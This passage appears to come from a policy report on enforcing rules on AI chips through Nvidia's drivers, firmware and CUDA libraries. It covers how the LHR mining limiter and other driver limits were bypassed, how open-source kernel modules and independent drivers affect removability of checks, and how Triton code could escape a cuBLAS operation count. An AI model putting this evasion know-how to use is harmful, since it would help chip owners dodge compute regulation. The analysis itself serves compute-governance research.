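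Nvidia responded within weeks with driver 512.95, which brought mining speeds back down to about half, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Latest Driver Update Tackles Cryptomining Crack*. But Murtaza (2022) noted in *Nvidia's latest Game Ready 512.95 driver restores LHR crypto mining limiter* that owners only had to stay on an older driver to keep their full speed. Dedicated mining machines don't need the improvements in new drivers, but casual miners also played games and would want them, so Tom's Hardware expected casual miners to suffer most.

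Here the weakness was in the host's code. A new driver ended the recovery, so the recovery must have depended on which driver the host was running, which was the owner's choice. The minimum version that Nvidia had set in the card's BIOS did not prevent this, because the drivers in question were newer than the minimum. Shilov's *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs* also mentions mining software whose built-in unlocking function needed administrator rights. A program that only rearranged its own calculations would not normally need them, so this one probably changed something in the driver or the card's settings.

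Ethereum made the limiter pointless in September 2022, when it stopped using mining and began to choose who adds transactions from among people who deposit coins. A month later a Reddit user found that Nvidia's latest drivers, 522.25 for Windows and 520.56.06 for Linux, no longer activated the limiter. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reports that the user's RTX 3080 Ti reached 112 MH/s, about twice its previous speed, and that Nvidia's release notes did not mention the change.

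An ordinary driver update lifted the limit, which shows that the driver had been enforcing it. The card's firmware could require an approved driver, but the circuits ran at full speed once that driver stopped slowing them.

The limiter's effect over its twenty months is hard to measure. Shilov judged that it "somewhat limited the appeal" of the cards to miners. Shortages, the price of Ethereum and the supply of unrestricted cards were changing at the same time, so sales figures alone would not show what the limiter did.

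### Limits that reserve features for dearer cards

The mining limiter was unusual in singling out a calculation. Nvidia has more often used its drivers, along with its licence terms, to reserve features for professional and data-centre products. Four examples concern these features:

- *Virtual GPUs* let several virtual machines, which are simulated computers on one host, share a card.
- *Video-encoding sessions* are streams of video that a card compresses at the same time.
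- *GPU passthrough* gives one virtual machine a whole card to itself.
- *Peer-to-peer transfers* move data directly from one GPU to another without a stop in the host's memory.

| Limit on consumer cards | Purpose | Where the check ran | How long it held | What Nvidia did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No virtual GPUs | To sell data-centre cards and software licences | Host driver, which read the card's identity number | From about 2013 until a public software bypass in 2021 | The next generation of data-centre cards already used a hardware function that consumer versions did not offer, and the bypass did not carry over |
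| Two encoding sessions at a time | To sell professional cards | Driver libraries on the host | Outsiders had published altered libraries by 2018 | Raised the limit in steps, to eight by 2024 |
| No passthrough to Windows virtual machines | To sell professional cards | Driver inside the virtual machine, which looked for signs of one | A few months in 2014 | Dropped the restriction in 2021 |
| No peer-to-peer transfers on the RTX 4090 | Not stated; the feature remained on professional cards | Kernel-mode driver | About a year and a half, until April 2024 | Continued to treat the feature as unsupported |

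People got around two of these limits by giving the driver false information. The owner of a virtual machine controls what the software inside it can detect, so hiding the signs of virtualisation was enough to make the driver start. The bypass for virtual GPUs made the driver identify a consumer card as the professional card built around the same chip. For the limits on encoding and peer-to-peer transfers, outsiders changed the driver's code instead.

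The mining limiter lasted longer than the passthrough check, even though people had a much stronger financial incentive to defeat it, plausibly because the card's firmware helped enforce it. The virtual-GPU case suggests something similar, since the bypass stopped working where the feature depended on hardware as well as on how the driver identified the card.

### From gaming cards to AI chips

The mining limiter only had to convince enough miners that an RTX 3060 was a poor investment, which it could do without being secure. PC Gamer gives the card's list price as $329, and Smith estimated in March 2021 that an unrestricted one earned about $5 a day in profit, enough to pay for the card in 66 days. At half speed, the card earns half as much while still using electricity, so the profit falls by at least half and the wait becomes 132 days or more. With the limiter partly defeated and the card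 running at 70 percent speed, the wait is at least 94 days, which still made the card less attractive than an unrestricted one.

A partial bypass usually matters more under a chip rule. If a law required a chip to run at no more than half speed, an owner who recovered 70 percent of full speed would exceed the limit by 40 percent. Miners also had legal alternatives, such as an RTX 3090, an older card or one of Nvidia's mining cards, so some had little reason to try to bypass the limiter. An AI company that can't lawfully buy unrestricted chips has more to gain from a bypass.

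Consumer cards attract many more attackers than data-centre GPUs. Anyone with a few hundred dollars could experiment on an RTX 3060, and a mining company had a commercial reason to distribute any bypass it found. Far fewer people can experiment on a data-centre GPU, so a public bypass might take longer to appear. This is the best reason to think a driver limit would last longer on AI chips than it did on gaming cards.

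But an owner with 10,000 chips can pay its own engineers to develop a bypass, and would have good reason to keep it secret. The dates in the history of LHR are when outsiders announced their bypasses, and a large mining business could have developed one earlier without telling anyone. Fourteen months is therefore a poor estimate of how long a similar check would hold against a well-funded AI developer.

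Workload detection would also be harder for AI than it was for Ethereum mining. Miners had to perform the exact calculation the network accepted, so Nvidia knew in advance what to look for, and a program still restored 70 percent of full mining speed within months. An AI developer can change the model's design, the number format, the size of each batch of data or the way the work is split between chips, and still end up with a useful model. A general limit on performance, such as those on the chips Nvidia has made for China, avoids this difficulty.

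Nvidia removed the limiter in October 2022, when it no longer served the company's interests. TechPowerUp suspected that Nvidia wanted to clear its stock of RTX 30 cards. Nvidia was free to drop its own commercial limit, but a government rule may have to last long after the manufacturer would prefer to drop it. People outside Nvidia learned of the removal only because a user measured his card's speed, so a regulator that relied on a limit in the driver would have to test every new release itself.

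## What did Nvidia's 2022 release of driver source code change?

In May 2022, while the mining limiter was still in force, Nvidia published the source code of the kernel-mode part of its Linux driver. Owners of its newer GPUs could now read this code, change it and build their own version. Any check placed there would be much easier to delete than one in machine code. But Nvidia had spent the previous year moving work from the host driver into firmware inside the GPU, and it kept that firmware closed.

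### What Nvidia published

Nvidia first released the code with its R515 driver series, under the GPL and MIT licences, which both allow anyone to modify it. The GPL requires people who distribute a modified version to share its source. A chip owner who changes the driver and runs it only on their own servers doesn't have to share the source with anyone.

The release covered Nvidia's Turing GPUs, which date from 2018, and the Ampere generation that followed. Nvidia considered the code ready for production only on data-centre chips, the ones that matter most for AI. Support for gaming and workstation cards was "alpha-quality", and their owners had to turn it on with a special setting. According to Nvidia's notes for an early version, the open modules also lacked power management and support for virtual GPUs.

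Nvidia kept the rest of the software closed and went on shipping the user-mode driver, the CUDA libraries and the GSP's firmware as compiled files. Even the public repository contains some closed code. It supplies certain boot loaders for the GSP as binary images, according to an Nvidia note quoted by Phoronix.

Nvidia also continued to develop the driver in private. With each release it publishes a snapshot of its internal code base, so outsiders can't see the individual changes made between releases. The company reviews patches from the public and may include them in a later release.

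### From an option to the default

R515 contained both open and closed kernel modules, and the owner chose one set at installation. In July 2024 Nvidia announced that the open modules gave equal or better application performance, and it made them the default from driver series 560. Two platforms, Blackwell and Grace Hopper (a Hopper GPU joined to an Nvidia CPU), could use only the open modules.

Nvidia has also been dropping the GPUs that can't use the open modules. Its *Unix graphics feature deprecation schedule* lists series 580 as the last to support the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations, none of which has a GSP. Arch Linux replaced its main Nvidia packages with the open ones when series 590 arrived, according to its *NVIDIA 590 driver drops Pascal and lower support*. Nvidia still offered closed modules for Turing through Hopper with series 595, although it recommended the open ones.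 Nvidia's *Driver Installation Guide* for series 610 gives instructions only for the open modules, in its *Kernel Modules* chapter.

Some features work only with the open modules. One is Confidential Computing, which protects a customer's data from whoever runs the host. Another is heterogeneous memory management, which lets the processor and the GPU use the same memory addresses. In 2022 Nvidia said Confidential Computing would build on this feature.

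Nvidia supports only an open-source kernel-mode driver for Blackwell chips, so a company that installs them runs a driver whose source code anyone can download. A rule-maker therefore can't ask Nvidia to hide a check in a closed version.

### How part of the driver moved into the GPU

Nvidia began moving driver work to the GPU System Processor (GSP) before the release. *Chapter 41. GSP Firmware*, from Nvidia's notes for driver 470.94, mentions a few products that already used GSP firmware by default. Driver 510.39 then made it available on data-centre GPUs from the T4 to the A100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Driver Unlocks Performance Boosting GPU System Processor*. Nvidia made the move for speed, because a processor on the GPU can reach the chip's internals faster than the host can.

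The part that moved is now the GSP's half of the Resource Manager, the driver's core. The half that stayed on the host reaches it through *remote procedure calls*. In a remote procedure call, one program asks another, running somewhere else, to carry out a function and return the result. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the messages travel through two queues. When an AI program first opens the GPU, the exchange runs roughly as follows:

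1. The user-mode driver asks the kernel-mode driver for a channel.
2. The host half of the Resource Manager puts a message with the request into the command queue.
3. The GSP reads the message, and its half of the Resource Manager sets up the channel on the chip.
4. The GSP puts the result into the status queue, and the host half passes it back.

The table shows where the main functions ended up.

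| Component | Functions | Source code |
|---|---|---|
| User-mode driver and CUDA libraries, on the host | Translating programs, choosing methods of calculation, writing commands for the GPU | Closed |
| Kernel modules, on the host | Finding the GPU and sending it firmware; giving applications access to queues and the doorbell; moving memory between host and GPU; forwarding requests to the GSP | Published |
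| GSP firmware, on the GPU | Initialising the chip, allocating its resources, managing clock speeds and temperature | Closed |

File sizes give a rough idea of how much code moved into the GSP's firmware. In 2022, the technical blog Threedots.ovh found that the main kernel module was 44 MB in its closed version and 6.3 MB in its open one. The GSP's firmware file was 39 MB. These sizes exaggerate the shift, because the closed module also contained firmware for other processors on the GPU, and only about 10 MB of the GSP file is the Resource Manager's instructions. Most of the rest is data.

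People disagreed about how much of the driver was left on the host. Hackaday's *NVIDIA Releases Drivers With Openness Flavor* (2022) observed that many features AMD and Intel put in their Linux kernel drivers are in Nvidia's closed firmware instead. Some OSNews readers dismissed the open modules as a thin layer that just passes calls along. Another reader replied that the modules had about a million lines of code, too many for a thin layer.

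For a chip rule, it matters whether a function is in the host half or the GSP's half. The owner can edit the host half to drop a request, change it or send a different one, but can't edit what the GSP does when it receives a request. If Nvidia put a ceiling on clock speed in the GSP's half, deleting lines from the published source would not remove it.

The setting that runs the driver without GSP firmware worked because the closed modules still had the code to do the firmware's work on the host. However, threedots.ovh found that the open modules contain only the code that relies on the GSP. So no driver that Nvidia supports on Blackwell can run without the GSP. It is less certain whether this is true for older chips, since Nvidia's notes for the 595 series still refer to closed modules running with the firmware disabled.

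Signed firmware can still be given false inputs if it relies on the host driver for facts such as the date or the customer's name. Encrypting the messages doesn't prevent this. In Confidential Computing, as Gu and colleagues describe it, the kernel-mode driver and the GSP agree on a secret and derive their encryption keys from it. That keeps out someone listening on the connection, but if the owner alters the driver, the altered driver still has the keys.

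### Why the versions have to match

Owners can't freely combine parts from different releases, because the kernel modules need GSP firmware and user-mode components from the same release. This applies even to minor updates. Debian's records show that when the modules went from release 535.247.01 to 535.261.03 in 2025, Nvidia's build instructions changed the required release for the other parts to match.

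The cause is that Nvidia changes the format of the messages between the parts. Suppose that in one release the third number in a message is an amount of memory, and that the next release inserts a new number before it. An old driver talking to the new firmware would put the amount in the wrong place, and the firmware would read it as something else. Software developers avoid this by promising to keep an interface stable. Phoronix notes that Nvidia makes no such promise for the GSP's firmware, and threedots.ovh reports the same for the interface between the kernel modules and the user-mode driver. (The forward-compatibility packages that let an older installation run newer CUDA software are an exception that Nvidia maintains on purpose.)

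Other drivers have the same problem. Courbot, an Nvidia engineer working on a new Linux kernel driver called Nova, wrote that Nova would at first support only firmware version 570.144 and would later drop that version for a newer one.

Using the right message formats doesn't prove that a driver is genuine. Nvidia's own instructions tell advanced users to install everything except the kernel modules, download the source code for the same version, and compile it. An owner can delete a check before compiling, and the driver will still use the right formats. Gu and colleagues added their own monitoring code to the kernel-mode driver, and the modified driver still worked with Nvidia's closed firmware in tests with releases 550.54.15 and 570.86.15 on an H100. Nouveau, a driver that Nvidia didn't write, can also use the firmware if it follows the right format.

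The usual ways of checking a machine's driver don't reveal whether it has been modified. One Linux command displays the driver module's licence, which shows whether the module is open or closed source, and a system file gives its version. Both details come from the module itself, so a modified copy can show exactly the same text.

Matching would restrict an owner if Nvidia added a check to the host driver and, in the same release, used rollback protection to make the GPU reject all older firmware. The owner couldn't keep using the old driver, because the GPU would no longer accept any firmware compatible with it. But they could remove the check from the new driver's source code and build the driver without it. With a closed driver, they would have to find and disable the check in compiled code.

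### Did publication make the driver easier to bypass?

Driver checks were weak before Nvidia released driver source code in May 2022. Outsiders had already got around its limits on video encoding and virtual GPUs, and most of its mining limiter, all of which were in closed drivers.

Publishing the source code reduced the effort needed to remove a check from the driver. According to Threedots.ovh, the closed module hides the names of its internal functions to make it harder to study. With the source code, an engineer can search for the check, read the surrounding code and remove it. The same small edit may work on the next release with little or no adjustment.

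The invented figures used earlier for the cost of evasion show who would benefit. They put a one-off software attack at $2 million and a physical attack at $5,000 per chip. If readable source code cut the software cost by nine-tenths, to $200,000, the totals per chip would change like this:

| Chips | Software attack at $2 million, per chip | Software attack at $200,000, per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $50,000 | $5,000 |
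| 100 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| 10,000 | $200 | $20 |

The saving would be negligible for an owner with 10,000 chips at $30,000 each. For an owner with 100 chips, the release cut the cost of the software attack from four times the physical attack's cost to less than half the physical attack's cost. The release therefore probably mattered most to small owners, who are not the main targets of rules on AI chips.

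Readable code does not guarantee a quick bypass either. The source code was already public when the RTX 4090 went on sale, yet the block on direct transfers between those cards lasted about a year and a half, perhaps because few people wanted the feature enough to look for a way around it.

Besides secrecy, Nvidia gave up the ability to have firmware check for its signature on the open modules. The mining limiter was partly protected by a handshake in which the card's start-up firmware rejected drivers without a valid signature. Owners who compile the kernel modules themselves can't add Nvidia's signature, so Nvidia's GPUs can't require it as long as the company supports drivers that owners build.

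The release also changed the licence. A reader of OSNews pointed out that Nvidia's closed-driver licence had banned using consumer cards in data centres, except for blockchain work, and that the company could no longer attach such a condition to the kernel modules. It could still attach one to the user-mode components or the firmware. An owner who edits the open modules no longer breaks a copyright licence, though export laws apply whatever the licence allows.

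### Is the published driver less secure?

Published source code also makes it easier for attackers to find flaws in the kernel-mode driver, and such a flaw might let an ordinary user take over the whole machine. Nvidia, however, said in its 2022 announcement that review by Linux users would improve the driver's quality and security.

There is some evidence that outsiders have helped improve the driver. In its list of changes, Nvidia credits them with fixes to how the driver reports a failed request for memory and with support for indirect branch tracking, a processor feature that makes it harder to hijack a running program. These contributions are modest, and they don't settle whether the driver now has fewer serious flaws than it would if it had stayed closed.

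For many chip rules, the answer hardly matters, because an owner with administrator rights can change the driver without exploiting a flaw. It matters more when a cloud company uses a driver check to restrict its customers. A customer who took over the machine through a flaw could remove the check, so the company benefits from anything that gets flaws fixed sooner.

The clearer advantage is that other people can inspect a check before they rely on it. A government's engineers could read the code to see what it measures and what it does when a limit is exceeded. A foreign buyer worried about hidden tracking could look for it in the kernel modules. Either could then compile the modules from that source instead of trusting modules compiled by Nvidia.

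However, outsiders can inspect the code only as far as the GSP. Most of the components behind Confidential Computing are closed, so Gu and colleagues had to piece together their functions from patents, a conference talk and the messages they could intercept. They still could not establish exactly how two of the chip's security processors divide the work of setting up the protected mode. Similarly, if a chip rule were in the firmware, the owner couldn't easily change it, but outsiders would have to trust Nvidia's account of what it does.

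### Why did Nvidia release the code?

Nvidia said it released the code so that developers could trace problems through the driver and companies that distribute Linux could package the modules and sign them with their own keys. It also wanted the driver to integrate more closely with the operating system, though not by adding this code to Linux itself, because the code does not follow the kernel's conventions.

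A reader of OSNews suggested a legal motive for the release. Linux reserves some of its internal functions for modules with a GPL licence, so Nvidia's closed driver couldn't use them. The reader's examples included a system for sharing memory buffers between devices, which Nvidia now supports for CUDA only in the open modules. This makes the explanation plausible, although Nvidia didn't give it in the announcement. According to Threedots.ovh, moving so much of the driver to the GSP also let Nvidia remove closed code from the operating system's kernel without publishing all of it.

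Some people have linked the release to the theft of Nvidia's files by Lapsus$, which had demanded open-source drivers about ten weeks earlier. On OSNews, one reader joked about a connection and another questioned it. According to Nvidia's announcement, the phased move to the GSP began the previous year, so the engineering was under way before the theft, though this doesn't show when the company decided to publish the code. Lapsus$ had also demanded the drivers for Windows and macOS, but Nvidia released only the kernel modules for Linux. Apart from the dates, there is no known evidence that the theft influenced the decision.

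## Can the chip run without the manufacturer's driver?

An owner who deletes a check from Nvidia's published kernel modules is still running a driver that Nvidia wrote. A driver written by someone else would never have contained the check, and Nvidia couldn't withdraw it. Outsiders have worked on such a driver, called Nouveau, for nearly two decades. It runs on most Nvidia chips, but it can't raise the clock speed on most cards from the generations between late 2014 and 2018, because that requires firmware signed by Nvidia.

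### What an independent driver has to do

An independent driver must do the work of both parts of Nvidia's driver. It must start the GPU's internal processors, set up memory so that each program can reach only its own data, and submit commands in exactly the format the chip accepts. The Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver* lists similar duties for the kernel part of Nouveau, along with power control.

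The driver also has to handle failures, which takes a lot of unglamorous work. In *gpu*, a set of changes from February, Courbot (2026) added a warning to Nova, a newer open-source driver for Nvidia chips. The warning appears when Nova finishes reading a message from the GSP and finds data left over, a strong sign of a bug. In May, Courbot was still fixing Nova's shutdown. When the operating system detached the driver, Nova left the GSP running and left in place a protected region of memory that has to be set up afresh at the next start. Someone with one graphics card can restart the computer, but a company training a model on thousands of chips needs a driver that recovers by itself, because some of those chips will fail during the run.

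Outsiders have to learn how the chip works before they can write a replacement driver. A driver controls a GPU largely by writing numbers into registers, small storage locations on the chip, and Nvidia has published little about what each number does. Ekstrand (2022) writes in *Introducing NVK* that the open-source developers learned most of what they knew from reverse engineering, CUDA's surprisingly detailed documentation and occasional help from Nvidia. Reverse engineering here mostly means studying the official driver at work, as Yan and colleagues did when they intercepted its doorbell signals. The resulting code set many values that the developers knew worked but couldn't explain.

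Nvidia has since published files that name the registers for graphics and computing, and developers can now use its kernel modules as a worked example. Ekstrand says neither is as good as documentation, but a developer can at least search them for a setting missing from the driver.

### The clock-speed lock

Nvidia's Kepler cards, from the GeForce 600 and 700 series, need no closed firmware files to run with Nouveau. This changed in September 2014 with the second batch of Maxwell cards, the generation after Kepler. *Status Report*, a presentation by Nouveau's developers (Herbst, Pitoiset and colleagues, 2016), explains that two pieces of firmware on these cards needed Nvidia's signature. One switches the graphics engine between programs, and without it the card can't accelerate anything. The other manages power, including clock speed and fans.

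Nvidia released the first piece of firmware in February 2016, seventeen months after the cards went on sale. For Pascal, the next generation, it quickly supplied the equivalent firmware for a chip that cost about $10,000, but it did not release firmware for the gaming cards until 2017. Until then, Nouveau could set up a display on those gaming cards but not accelerate 3D graphics, according to Phoronix's *Trying Out Nouveau's Accelerated Pascal Support With DRM-Next, Mesa 17.2-dev*.

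The power-management firmware was the lasting problem. These cards start at a low clock speed, and Nouveau couldn't raise it. It couldn't control the fans either, which would have made higher speeds risky. The project's own page, *Nouveau*, gave "little hope" that this would change. In April 2025, *NVK enabled for Maxwell, Pascal, and Volta GPUs* (Ekstrand, 2025) still described most cards from those three generations as "stuck forever at boot clocks".

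Larabel, in *GTX 1000 Series Nouveau Pascal*, compared the speed of Nouveau and Nvidia's driver in April 2017. In the game Xonotic, at 4K resolution and the highest quality, a GTX 1070 produced 24.9 frames per second with Nouveau and 249.3 with Nvidia's driver. A cheaper GTX 1050 produced 7.4 with Nouveau and 104.2 with Nvidia's driver. Nouveau therefore ran the game at between 7 and 10 percent of the speed of Nvidia's driver.

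The signature requirement doesn't explain all of that gap, because Nvidia's driver was also better written. The first Maxwell cards, released in February 2014, help separate the two causes. They didn't have the requirement, so their owners could raise the clock speed by hand. *Nouveau Reclocking DRM-Next 4.12* includes results for one of them, the GTX 750 Ti, in all three conditions. The figures are average frames per second.

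| Game | Nouveau, start-up clocks | Nouveau, raised clocks | Nvidia's driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-Strike: Global Offensive | 14 | 52 | 116 |
| Dota 2 | 6 | 22 | 77 |
| Xonotic, 4K, low quality | 24 | 167 | 289 |

Raising the clocks made Nouveau roughly four times as fast in the first two games and seven times as fast in Xonotic. Nvidia's driver was still 1.7 to 3.4 times as fast as that. If the locked cards behaved similarly, low clock speed contributed more to their tenfold deficit than driver quality did. The tests used games, but a low clock speed also slows matrix multiplication.

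### How much the lock proves

The lock lasted far longer than Nvidia's mining limiter, which outsiders had largely defeated within fifteen months. More than ten years after the first locked cards went on sale, Nouveau's developers still had no practical way to run most of them at full speed. This is good evidence that a signature check inside a chip can stop people who control everything on the host.

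Nouveau's history is weaker evidence about what a rich and determined owner could do, because the project had very few people. Ekstrand describes a couple of part-time developers at the Linux company Red Hat and a changing group of volunteers, the best of whom soon found paid work on something else. The lock also drove people away. In 2016 Herbst and colleagues listed "losing interest in new platforms" among its effects.

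People also had little to gain by breaking it, because owners who wanted full speed could install Nvidia's own driver for free. A Nouveau user with a slow card had mostly lost the satisfaction of using open-source software. A miner with a limited RTX 3060 had a stronger motive to break the limit, since the miner was losing money every day.

Nouveau's developers faced a legal obstacle as well as a technical one. They couldn't sign their own firmware, but Nvidia's driver raised the clock speed on the same cards, so signed firmware that could do it must have existed. Herbst and colleagues asked Nvidia for the right to redistribute firmware and for documentation of how a driver should communicate with it. An owner who didn't care about copyright might have extracted the firmware from Nvidia's software and worked out how to communicate with it, which would have been hard but wouldn't have required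 forging a signature.

So the signature prevented outsiders from writing replacement firmware, but speeds were also low because Nvidia didn't give Nouveau a usable copy of its own firmware.

### How access to GSP firmware changed this

Nvidia had prepared cut-down firmware for open-source drivers. According to Ekstrand, it probably lacked features and had been tested less than the firmware in Nvidia's own driver, so some cards failed for reasons the developers couldn't discover. From the Turing generation onwards, the GSP's firmware could start the whole chip and load the other firmware the chip needed. When Nvidia published its kernel modules in 2022, it said that Nouveau could use this firmware, including its functions for managing clock speed and temperature.

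Nouveau's developers then added support for the GSP, optional at first, as Phoronix's *Red Hat's Long, Rust'ed Road Ahead For Nova As Nouveau Driver Successor* reports. Because Nvidia had made the firmware available, this gave them a way to reach full clock speeds on Turing and later cards without breaking any signature. Older cards have no GSP, so they stayed slow.

AMD's GPUs show that an independent driver can work well on chips that require signed firmware. AMD develops its Linux kernel-mode driver, AMDGPU, in the open as part of Linux. The firmware is closed, and a security processor on the chip validates it before other parts of the GPU run it, but AMD supplies it for use with the open driver. In 2022 Ekstrand described RADV, an open-source graphics driver for AMD's cards, as mature and very fast, and hoped that Nvidia's cards would one day have a comparable driver.

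A manufacturer enforcing a chip rule can't count on keeping independent drivers slow if it gives every customer the firmware those drivers need, as Nvidia now does with its Linux drivers.

### The independent drivers in 2026

Several projects now replace different parts of Nvidia's software. NVK is a user-mode driver for *Vulkan*, a standard interface for graphics and general calculation on GPUs from many makers. Nova is a kernel-mode driver. LibreCUDA and tinygrad are for computing, and Tiny Corp, which makes tinygrad, has also written a driver for macOS.

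| Project | Nvidia software it replaces | Signed firmware | Data-centre chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouveau | Kernel-mode driver | Loads several files on older chips, GSP firmware on newer ones | Covers some, including Nvidia's Tesla line |
| NVK | User-mode driver, for Vulkan programs | Relies on what the kernel-mode driver loads | Hopper support untested in 2025 |
| Nova | Kernel-mode driver | Loads GSP firmware | Aimed at Turing and later; unfinished |
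| LibreCUDA | User-mode driver, for CUDA programs | Relies on what Nvidia's kernel-mode driver loads | Unclear |
| tinygrad's NV backend | CUDA runtime and user-mode driver | Relies on what the kernel-mode driver loads | Unclear |
| Tiny Corp's macOS driver | The whole host driver | Presumably loads GSP firmware | Demonstrated on a gaming card |

NVK has advanced quickly. Ekstrand, Herbst and Dave Airlie of Red Hat began it in 2022, almost from scratch, using the register names Nvidia had just published. That October it ran only a little over a tenth of the official Vulkan tests and passed about 98 percent of those. By late 2025 it supported Vulkan 1.4 and met the official standard on cards as old as Kepler, according to the summary of *Nouveau/NVK Update* (Ekstrand, 2025).

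In *nvk*, Airlie (writing as airlied, 2025) describes spending time over about a month on support for Blackwell, after which the driver passed all the Vulkan tests on those cards. An Nvidia employee had already done the first kernel work, which used firmware from Nvidia's 570 series. Ekstrand's slides credit the Blackwell work mostly to four people, who had trouble buying the cards. A handful of engineers can therefore support a new generation in months if they start from a working driver and Nvidia helps.

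Collabora, the software consultancy that employs Ekstrand, says in *Mesa 25.2 brings new hardware support for Nouveau users* that most NVK developers have no access to Hopper hardware, so they couldn't test their code for it. But a company with 10,000 Hopper chips would have plenty of hardware for testing.

NVK can also run some of Nvidia's own compiled code. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's open-source NVK Vulkan driver gets experimental DLSS support in Mesa 26.2* describes a feature that loads Nvidia's CUDA binaries for DLSS, which uses AI to enlarge and sharpen game images. This lets a small AI workload run without Nvidia's user-mode driver. Nvidia's full driver is still the better choice for professional graphics cards, according to a summary of Phoronix's May 2026 tests that LinuxBot reposted in *Nouveau vs. NVIDIA R595 Linux Driver For Workstation Graphics Performance*.

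Nova is the planned successor to Nouveau's kernel part for Turing and later chips. Its developers write it in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. According to Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver*, Nova's core can instruct the firmware to divide one GPU into several virtual ones. Anyone can change Nova's code, but the project is not independent of Nvidia, because although Red Hat planned the driver, Nvidia engineers, including Courbot, now contribute to it.

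Nova is also unfinished. *NVIDIA's Nova Driver Continues Being Built Up In Linux 7.2* (Larabel, 2026) described it in June as still taking shape. An earlier workshop had included CUDA and other computing interfaces on its agenda (LPC, *Nova GPU Workshop*), and in October Krummrich and Hubbard gave a talk on the project's status and roadmap (*Nova*, 2026).

The computing projects are closer to what an AI developer would need. tinygrad is a framework for AI models, like PyTorch but much smaller. xl0 explains in *Misc 2* that it can use Nvidia GPUs either through the CUDA runtime or through an option named NV, which skips that library and communicates with the driver directly. *LibreCUDA* loads compiled CUDA programs and launches them through the GPU's command queue, without Nvidia's user-mode driver. It still sends set-up requests to Nvidia's kernel-mode driver, so a check on opening channels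 would affect it.

Nvidia offers no current driver for macOS, but Tiny Corp has written one. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia RTX 5090 runs on macOS with new custom driver* reports that Tiny Corp's driver runs Blackwell cards, though software still limits their performance.

These projects would have to do much more to support a large training run, which needs fast links between GPUs, good recovery from faults and weeks of stable operation. There is no public evidence that any of them has managed this on data-centre chips. An owner who wanted to remove a check would do better to edit Nvidia's published modules, which already support such chips. Independent drivers would matter more if Nvidia stopped publishing the source code for a future generation of chips, because owners would then have no official code to edit.

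### Can AI tools write the driver?

Writing a driver takes a lot of skilled labour, which AI coding tools may reduce. 3DTested's *AMD VP uses AI to create Radeon Linux userland driver in Python* reports that Anush Elangovan, an AMD vice president, published an experimental driver for computing on Radeon GPUs. He says Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote all the code. The driver is a test tool that works through AMD's existing Linux interfaces and cannot replace AMD's full software.

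Other developers have used AI for maintenance. *Linux developers are using AI vibe coding to keep vintage AMD GPUs* (Klotz) describes a clean-up of an old AMD driver using GitHub Copilot. The Linux kernel project now requires developers to label AI-assisted code and holds them responsible for testing it. A review program based on Claude Code replied to Courbot's February patches on Nova.

None of these cases includes a measurement of the time saved. They also started from documented interfaces or working code, which Nouveau's developers lacked for most of the project's history. But Nvidia's published modules now give an AI tool a working example for Nvidia's chips too, and an owner of the chips can test the result on real hardware. The one-off effort of writing an independent driver will probably keep falling. Faster coding would not help the owner change the signed firmware, though.

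### What an independent driver escapes

A complete independent driver avoids every check in Nvidia's host software, because none of that software runs. Replacing only the kernel-mode driver is enough to avoid checks in Nvidia's kernel modules, but avoiding checks in the user-mode driver requires replacing that driver too.

Limits set by fuses still apply, and so do limits in the GSP's firmware, whichever driver loads it.

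But the developers of an independent driver choose which signed firmware it loads. Nouveau's Blackwell support and the plans for Nova both started with firmware from the 570 series, which is now well behind Nvidia's own driver. If Nvidia introduced a limit in new firmware, people using an independent driver on existing chips could keep using the previous version, unless rollback protection blocked it.

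## Can AI work run without CUDA's libraries?

An owner can escape a check in a CUDA library without changing the driver, by doing the library's work some other way. People use "without CUDA" to describe two ways of doing this: replacing the library but keeping the Nvidia chip, or moving the work to a chip from another maker, such as AMD or Huawei. In the first case, the chip that the rule covers still does the work, but the check never runs. In the second, no Nvidia code is involved, so any check has to come from the other maker.

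### A library that counts operations

If a rule required cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix library, to count the arithmetic operations it performs, regulators could use the count. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, the total number of operations used in training helps determine which models are subject to stricter requirements.

Multiplying a matrix of *M* rows and *K* columns by one of *K* rows and *N* columns takes about 2*MNK* operations, because each of the *MN* results needs *K* multiplications and about as many additions. If all three sizes are 8,192, the total is about 1.1 trillion operations. cuBLAS receives the sizes with every request, so it could add 2*MNK* to a running total with almost no slowdown.

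A program with its own multiplication code would escape this count, as well as the clock-cycle limit in the earlier example. An owner who ran 90 percent of the operations outside cuBLAS could perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations and report only 10<sup>24</sup>. So the usefulness of the count depends on how easily people can get other code that is fast enough.

### How Triton gets from Python to the chip

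The best-known source of such code is Triton, an open-source language and compiler for writing GPU programs in Python. The programmer describes operations on blocks of numbers, called tiles, and the compiler decides how the chip's threads share the work. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) describes Triton as an integral part of PyTorch's compile function, so many people use it without choosing to.

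A blog post by PyTorch follows a small Triton program that adds two lists of 98,432 numbers on a V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. The program goes through these stages:

1. The compiler reads the structure of the Python function and rewrites it in Triton-IR, an intermediate language that is independent of the chip. The expression "x + y" becomes one instruction that adds two blocks of 1,024 numbers.
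2. The compiler converts this to a second intermediate language with details of the target chip. For the V100, each thread handles four neighbouring numbers at a time, with 32 threads to a group and four groups to a block.
3. It converts the result to LLVM-IR, the intermediate language of an open-source compiler project that many programming languages share. The instructions now add single numbers.
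4. It writes PTX, Nvidia's published intermediate language, where the addition appears as the instruction add.f32.
5. An assembler translates the PTX into machine code for the V100.

Nvidia's driver then loads the machine code and launches it. A matrix multiplication runs the same way, and the program never calls cuBLAS, so the count stays at zero.

The first four stages are open source, but for the last one Triton normally uses ptxas, a closed-source Nvidia program. A packaging patch in an Oak Ridge National Laboratory code repository shows that Triton's Nvidia section also links to the CUDA driver library. Triton on an Nvidia chip therefore avoids CUDA's math libraries but still depends on other parts of CUDA.

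### PTX by hand, TileLang and Vulkan

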